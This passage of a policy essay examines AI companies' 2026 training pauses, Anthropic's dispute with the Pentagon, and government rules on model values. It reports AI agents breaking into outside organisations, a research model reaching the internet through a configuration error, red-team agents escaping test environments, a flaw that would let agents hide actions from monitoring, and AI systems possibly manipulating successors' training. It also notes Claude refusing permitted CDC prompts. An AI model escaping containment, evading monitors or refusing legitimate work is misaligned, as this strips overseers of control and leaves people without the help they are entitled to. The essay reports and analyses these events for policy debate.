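Long contracts make waiting more expensive. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes regardless of its sales. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026.

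A long delay could also reduce the value of employees' shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees hold an estimated $232 billion in the company's shares. But haste can drive staff away. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a rush towards self-improving superintelligence.

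### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, required the company to have specific safeguards in place before its models reached certain levels of capability. PC Gamer quotes its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, in the third version of the policy.

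Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains why the company gave up the pledge. It says that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up the pledge because it expected to lose ground, before any pause had caused such a loss. This fits the second half of the objection's conclusion, that the prospect of loss can keep anyone from agreeing to wait.

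In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed competition, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of telling when a model has become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic had introduced the previous level of safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but some safeguards for future models, such as protection against theft by the most capable state hackers, were more than any single company could provide.

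*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research centre GovAI, describes another argument for the change. The old policy gave a company a reason not to declare its model dangerous, because it would then face very costly safeguards or even a pause. Critics reply that others had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that breaking it made later trust and coordination harder, both between companies and with governments.

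Whether one company pausing makes the world safer depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Their combined risk is 9.6%. If one stops and the others don't change, the risk falls to 7.8%. If the others absorb its customers and researchers and become more dangerous, the benefit shrinks, and it disappears once each company's risk reaches about 2.5%. On these numbers, Anthropic's argument works only if its absence would make every other company at least a quarter more dangerous. That is plausible if the others depend on its safety research, but much less so if they are already moving as fast as they can.

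Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- *Anthropic is ahead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
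- *Everyone is careful.* If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to. Its commitments apply where waiting would lose it little ground, either because nobody is close behind or because its rivals are being careful too. It has not promised to delay in a close race against careless rivals. Even when Anthropic leads, the promise lasts only as long as the lead, so a six-month lead would allow at most six months for slow deliberation.

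OpenAI had adopted a milder clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

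OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has released something dangerous, which makes it harder to use as an excuse than a forecast would be. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and the clause lets the least careful developer weaken protections at another company by releasing a model.

### The pauses of 2026

Even so, companies did stop some of their work in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found signs that its forthcoming Astra model might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and Fortune (2026)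 noted that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. During the pause it tightened security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. Some of them succeeded. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. In late September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

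Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

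| Company and month of announcement | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Securing its research systems and extending monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | No end date given | Gathering more evidence that the model behaves as intended |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Alignment and security work |
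| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | October release shelved | Poor results in safety evaluations |

These cases refute the strongest version of the objection, that competition prevents any company from stopping at all. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. It does not seem to have lost customers as a result. thezvi judged that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, when both of OpenAI's training pauses began.

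Holding back a finished model may have been a bigger competitive setback. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and after reading the October prospectus, thezvi rated Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next versions appeared. This fits the objection, although Opus 5.5 might have led anyway.

All of the pauses in the table were prompted by security failures or doubts about whether a model was safe. A company whose agents have broken into other firms has selfish reasons to stop, since it could face lawsuits and lose customers. It also knows what it has to fix and can resume once it has done so. A company that stopped to work out what its AI should ultimately serve would have no recent accident to justify the pause and no obvious point at which to resume.

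The pauses were also very short compared with serious deliberation. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, while Ireland's deliberation on abortion took about 22 times as long. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, a rival that kept working would increase that length by about 15% in 25 days.

A few cases from one summer also don't show how a company in a weaker position would behave. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the leaders, and OpenAI was close to releasing Astra when it announced its first pause. A company in fifth place might lose its investors if it paused for the same two weeks. The known cases are also a biased sample, because companies announce the pauses they make but rarely the ones they decide against.

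Outsiders also have to rely heavily on the companies' own accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A rival deciding whether to match a pause would want much better evidence.

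### Who could choose to wait longer

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, and it gained many new shareholders. Legal experts told NPR that concern for the share price could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against a social mission, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of its seven directors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned that founders and employees could do this in a dispute over holding a model back for a few months of further tests.

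Anthropic's founders could also protect a delay from outside investors. They jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi, so investors can't outvote them. How long Anthropic waits would then depend largely on the seven founders, who each have a stake worth more than $20 billion.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower progress. Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The company said the appeal concerned future models able to fully automate AI research, not current ones. That distinction was harder to maintain two months later. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told regulators to treat one of its own thresholds, for AI dramatically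 accelerating AI progress, as reached.

Under Anthropic's policy, an expected doubling in the pace of progress can be enough to reach the threshold, so Claude may still need people to improve it. Reaching the threshold calls for extra safeguards, such as closer monitoring of AI development inside the company. Anthropic's shares began trading nine days later, as planned. Its founders had told investors that safety might require slower progress, and the company has promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

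### Revising values while models ship

No AI company is known to have held back a model to settle what values it should have. Companies instead write down their current answer, train models on it, and change it later. In 2023 Anthropic used a list of principles taken from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much fuller document, which it calls a constitution (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic released several Claude models while still writing it. A draft that a user extracted from one of these models in November 2025 was less than half as long as the version published two months later.

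In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic accepts that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. It also acknowledges that competition and limited time affect its efforts to do right by Claude and the world. Although the company has strong reasons to present its process as adequate, it is unusually direct in admitting that premise 3 describes its own situation.

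Still, revising a document while models ship is a modest form of ongoing human reflection, and competition has not stopped it. It puts a company at little disadvantage because nobody has to wait. Fast turnover even helps, since a correction reaches most customers within months if most revenue comes from models less than six months old. The weakness is that the company deliberates alone, apart from occasional public consultations, and Lawfare notes that it is unclear whether outside examiners will have real authority to amend the constitution. The document also does not fully cover some of Anthropic's specialised models.

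Correcting mistakes in this way works only while people can replace a model with one that has different values. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it after its developer has reconsidered. Automated research creates a more serious problem. Anthropic's safety policy lists the danger that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. If that happened, the company could amend its constitution and still get a model with the old values.

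## What governments demand of AI systems now

A company that revises its model's values between releases may face a government that wants a particular answer immediately. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted that Anthropic let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused two uses, and the government tried to exclude it from federal business. China and the United States have also issued rules about the values that AI models express. Neither government waited for public deliberation about what AI should serve, so these are examples of premise 2 of the objection in which a state is the party unwilling to wait.

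### The demand for all lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon began using a dedicated version called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

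That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

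Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He did not think Claude could run lethal weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The objection to weapons would lapse if the technology improved, while the objection to surveillance would last until the law changed.

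Each side then publicly committed to a demand that the other could not accept, which made it hard for either to back down. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Later that month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

An argument about a real operation worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas mission that the press identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Defence officials began to ask whether they could depend on the model. The evidence in the California case is weaker than this account suggests. An Anthropic executive had commented to a software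 supplier, but nobody at the company tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

### The threats, the designations and OpenAI's agreement

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with any part of the government. Hegseth said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to supply what national defence needs. The Pentagon would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

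The two threats contradict each other, as Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the California case, because a supplier can hardly be both indispensable and too dangerous to use. The government never carried out its threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could make a company retrain a model as well as deliver it.

Three days is very little time for such a decision. Ireland deliberated on abortion for about 18 months. On 26 February Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The company could answer within two days only because it had already decided what it would refuse.

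The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and forbade anyone doing business with the US military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received the formal designations on 4 March in two letters, each citing a different law. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

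OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the principles OpenAI published in July. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions". As written, these limits look at least as broad as the two Anthropic had insisted on. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater".

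Either the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly the limits it punished Anthropic for demanding, or OpenAI's limits leave the final decision with the government. It is unclear from OpenAI's summary which is true. OpenAI says there that companies should help inform decisions about AI in national security but should not make them alone, a more accommodating position than Anthropic's. In either case, the Pentagon had a replacement ready for Anthropic, as premise 3 of the objection implies would happen to a supplier that holds back.

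The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. Hegseth's ban on other companies was far more serious. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A government that buys little from a company can therefore still put great pressure on it through other government suppliers.

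### Why the two courts differed

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had issued designations under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that challenges under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenge to the other designation and to the orders from Trump and Hegseth went to Lin's court in San Francisco. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation before it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war.

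The final rulings came a month apart and went in opposite directions.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
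| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The Pentagon's procedural failures | Unlawful | Harmless |
| Outcome | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Congress passed Section 3252 out of concern about hackers, counterfeit parts and malicious code. Lin held that the law covers covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model and switch it off. It argued instead that it didn't trust the company because of its conduct in the press. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and that they had violated its rights to free speech and due process. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

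The law before the D.C. Circuit has no such limit to adversaries. Anthropic argued that the law's phrase "otherwise manipulate" should mean something similar to the sabotage listed beside it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the phrase more broadly, to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

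Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, she thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security.

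The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she had applied a different law. The wording of the laws explains why only one designation needed a hostile party, but not why the judges disagreed about the government's motive when they were looking at the same events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and was punished only after it refused the clause. But the refusal and the public quarrel came in the same week, so the timing fits either explanation.

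Lin has the better evidence on the wider measures. If the Pentagon wanted different contract terms, it had a reason to stop buying Claude, but not to forbid an aircraft manufacturer from using it in its payroll department. The government admitted that it had no legal authority for that ban. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and contracts, and the refused clause is a plausible motive for that by itself.

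### When training counts as manipulation

The appeal ruling matters beyond this dispute because of how it treats training. A user who breaks a contractual limit may face a lawsuit, but the model still does what the user asks. If the limit is trained into the model, the model refuses the request even when the contract allows it.

Lin found that the two disputed limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce its terms by technical means. The company also cannot alter a model after delivering it. To change anything, it must train a new version, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before using.

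Considering the same product, Katsas concluded instead that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and government users had sometimes met such refusals. In 2025, for example, the public version of Claude rejected some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

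The fear has some basis. Testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, which might include a war. But every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests and could hide a refusal in an update, so the Pentagon could use the same reasoning to exclude any supplier. Anthropic differed because it had announced which uses it objected to, and a rule that penalises the announcement gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about their own objections.

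Mondaq (2026), in a note for government contractors, concludes that ordinary training and safety guardrails can now qualify as manipulation if they might disrupt something the government wants to do. The same would apply to a model whose limits came from a long public deliberation. Suppose a citizens' assembly concluded that AI must never select human targets, and a developer trained its model to follow that rule. A defence secretary who disagreed could exclude the model just as Hegseth excluded Claude. The developer could avoid this by selling the military a copy without the limit, but the rule would then bind every customer except the military, which has the most weapons.

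### After the appeal ruling

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision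 when he wrote on 20 November.

For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from work that contractors do for it. Those contractors can generally use Claude in unrelated business, and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the Pentagon had already moved about two thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors.

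In November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a value of almost $2 trillion, Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms forbid weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but RedState's account of the case lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic permits. Meanwhile, other parts of the government have worked with the company on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws in software.

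The affair did not ruin Anthropic or make it give up its two limits. It is weaker evidence about what a smaller company would do, since a start-up that earned half its revenue from defence contractors might have signed immediately.

### The best case for each side

The government's argument is about who has the authority to decide. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* restates a brief the institute filed for the government, which argues that officials answerable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. A supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means well. Michael said that when Anthropic offered to allow exceptions to its limits, it expected the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it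 needed one, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on.

The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the refused purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. This makes its position more principled, since it was objecting to a private company having a veto at all. It also weakens the claim that the limits endangered soldiers, because banning uses the Pentagon does not plan has little effect in the field.

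Anthropic's case starts from its knowledge of Claude, which it believed would make mistakes with lethal force. A manufacturer may refuse to certify a machine for a job it cannot do safely. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, so it was declining to take part rather than preventing the government from acting. On surveillance, Anthropic also argued that "all lawful uses" is only as firm a limit as the law, which legislators wrote before a machine could read everyone's messages at once.

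Neither side was proposing to let the public work out the answer, since Anthropic's limits came from its own managers and the Pentagon's clause from defence officials. But Anthropic's position left the question more open. Congress could have passed a law permitting or forbidding the two uses while Claude was not used for them, and the Pentagon could have bought another model in the meantime. By contrast, once a surveillance system is running, its operators have a stake in keeping it.

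The government is entitled to choose its own suppliers, as Lin accepted. Its attempt to punish a supplier for arguing in public is much harder to defend, and it does more damage to slow deliberation over AI's values. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how the technology might go wrong. Slow deliberation needs those people to speak, including when the government is their customer.

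### Chinese and American rules on model values

China has gone further than the Pentagon, since it regulates what models generate for everyone. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release and about four months after the first draft. They require services to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, patriotism and the rule of law. They also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms national unity.

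A technical standard from 2024 turned these phrases into tests. A developer must assemble at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A company therefore has to train its model to answer political questions in an acceptable way, because a model that avoided politics altogether would not comply.

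The measures apply to services for the public in China, so they don't cover a laboratory's internal model. They are also hard to enforce on copies that leave the country. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download. Within a month the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity could remove those values quickly because it had the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's website cannot retrain it this way.

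The American order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, not to their commercial versions. Under its two principles, models should be truthful and should be neutral, without favouring "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can comply by disclosing the instructions, specifications or tests behind its model.

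A neutrality rule could help people who are still deliberating, because it discourages developers from settling disputed questions for everyone. Its effect depends largely on who decides what is neutral. The order names one dogma and leaves officials to decide what else counts as one, so an administration could use it to remove its opponents' assumptions from AI systems while overlooking its own. This would be harder if a panel with members from several parties made those decisions.

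### How to judge a demand

These cases suggest sorting demands by whether they set a use, a default or the model's values. The Pentagon's clause was about use, meaning what one customer may do with the system. The neutrality order mostly sets a default, since a user can still ask for a partisan speech and get one. China's rule sets values, because the user cannot switch them off. These categories can overlap. If a company has trained its model to refuse a use, a customer who demands that use is also demanding a change to the model's values, at least in that customer's copy.

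It also matters how many copies the demand reaches and what it would take to reverse it.

| Demand | What it sets | Which copies | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause | Use | The Pentagon's | New contract or new law |
| Defense Production Act order (threatened) | Use, and perhaps values | The Pentagon's | Court ruling or a later president |
| US order on neutrality | Mostly a default | Those that federal agencies buy | A later president |
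| China's generative AI measures | Values | Every service for the public in China | New rules and retraining |

None of the demands amounts to lock-in on these tests. A later government could withdraw each of them, and people elsewhere can keep using models with other values while they deliberate. The situation would be worse if every major state imposed the same values, or if developers trained a single model to satisfy their most demanding customer and sold it to everyone. Anthropic avoided the second problem by making Claude Gov a separate product.

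The number of copies affected can be a misleading measure of a demand's danger, though, when the customer is powerful. The neutrality order may affect thousands of office assistants without giving anyone much control over other people, but a single copy of a model running mass surveillance could identify everyone organising to have it switched off. Someone judging a demand should therefore ask whether the use it permits would weaken the voters, courts or legislators who could later reverse it. Of the two uses Anthropic refused, domestic surveillance clearly would, and autonomous weapons would too if a government turned them on its own citizens.

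## What war and emergency have done to deliberation

Voters, courts and legislators have lost power in many wars and emergencies, and have often recovered it. These cases help us judge whether slow deliberation over AI's values would stop when a threat appeared, and whether it would resume afterwards.

### The Roman dictatorship

The classic design for emergency rule comes from the Roman Republic. Two consuls, elected each year, normally shared power, and each could veto the other. In a grave crisis, a consul named a dictator, whom no other official could overrule. In *Roman Dictatorship*, the legal theorist van den Berge dates the first recorded dictatorship to 501 BC and counts another 87 by 202 BC. Admirers from Machiavelli onwards credited the office's success to two limits. The dictator served a short term, which Rousseau put at six months at most, and he could not change the constitution,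 because his task was to preserve it.

Historians now think both limits were much looser. Six of the 94 recorded dictators seem to have stayed in office well beyond six months, apparently without controversy, and seven passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. According to van den Berge, who draws on the legal historian Marc de Wilde, custom restrained dictators more than law did. The most important custom was *fides publica*, an official's religious, moral and legal duty to act in good faith toward the public.

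There is no record of anyone abusing the Roman dictatorship before the first century BC. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after 120 years of disuse, and used its powers against his personal enemies. Julius Caesar held it four times and finally became permanent dictator. Machiavelli blamed the ambition of the two generals, whose armies were loyal to them. Good habits had protected the constitution for centuries, but they failed once a general could use his army to override them.

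### The United States and Britain at war

In April 1861, with Congress out of session and Washington nearly cut off, Abraham Lincoln authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court decide whether the detention is lawful. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled within weeks that only Congress could do this. Lincoln ignored the ruling, and Congress approved the suspension in 1863. The following year a military commission in Indiana sentenced Lambdin Milligan, a lawyer who opposed the war, to hang, although the state's ordinary courts were open.

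In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court held that the army may not try civilians where civilian courts are open. Justice David Davis wrote that the temper of the times during the war "did not allow that calmness in deliberation and discussion" that such a question needs. The fighting had been over for a year by then, so the ruling did more for later defendants than for people the army had held during the war. However, the North did hold its presidential election on schedule during the war, in 1864, even though Lincoln had predicted that August that he would probably lose.

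Britain postponed its general election during the Second World War. The law limited each parliament to five years, so the one elected in November 1935 should have ended in 1940. Instead, Parliament passed five acts that each extended its life by a year, and the next general election came in July 1945. Members kept debating throughout the war. In May 1940, a two-day debate about the failed campaign in Norway brought down the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain. In the 1945 election, with Japan still fighting, voters removed his successor, Winston Churchill.

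The internment of Japanese Americans had longer-lasting effects. In February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed an order under which the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Roughly two thirds were American citizens. In December 1944, a day after the army announced the end of the mass exclusion, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had refused to leave, in *Korematsu v. United States*.

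In his *Korematsu* dissent, Justice Robert Jackson warned that a military order lasts no longer than the emergency, but that a court's approval of it lies about "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. The last camp closed in 1946, and Congress apologised and granted each survivor $20,000 in 1988, but the Supreme Court did not repudiate the decision until 2018.

These cases are encouraging on the whole, but they come from countries that won their wars. In July 1940, after the French army's defeat, parliament voted full powers to Marshal Pétain, and the Third Republic never returned.

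### How often emergencies do lasting damage

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019 (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2024, introduction), which is enough cases to look for patterns.

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The paper's first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, so the estimate depends on how researchers do the analysis. They also note one of the most dramatic cases, Turkey, where an emergency declared for three months after a failed coup in 2016 lasted two years.

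They compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy as well as something that makes it worse. An invented example shows how harmful emergencies could look even if they were only a symptom. Suppose that 20 of 100 democracies are fragile, with a 13% chance of eroding each year, and the other 80 are sound, with a 2% chance. Eight fragile countries and twelve sound ones declare emergencies, which have no effect on these risks. The countries under emergency would still have an average risk of 6.4%, which is 75% higher than the 3.65% average for the rest. Researchers can adjust for the signs of fragility they can measure, but they can't measure a leader's private plans.

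The law review essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* also questions the common claim that terrorism causes democratic decline, because the claim has little theory or evidence behind it. The essay tentatively concludes that terrorism does more harm by strengthening the state's means of repression and damaging democratic politics than through emergency powers themselves.

Natural disasters allow a cleaner test, because governments can't cause earthquakes the way they can provoke uprisings. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) summarise their study of up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, even after allowing for the number of people affected. Human rights also suffered more where governments could easily declare an emergency. But constitutions aren't assigned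 at random, and a badly run state might both grant its president sweeping powers and handle floods poorly.

The cause is harder to identify when the threat is political. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020) found that, in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, states of emergency generally led to substantially more government repression. Countries already under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. This casts doubt on how well emergencies work, but governments may have declared them when they expected more violence.

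*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether deliberation resumes after an emergency. Across 850 emergencies, a fair share of countries very quickly regained their earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and some countries may never have recovered. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) examined a similar set of 853 declarations and classed 115, about 13%, as unlawful because the government broke the rules for declaring an emergency, exceeded its powers or stayed past the maximum term. Autocracies committed these violations more often than democracies.

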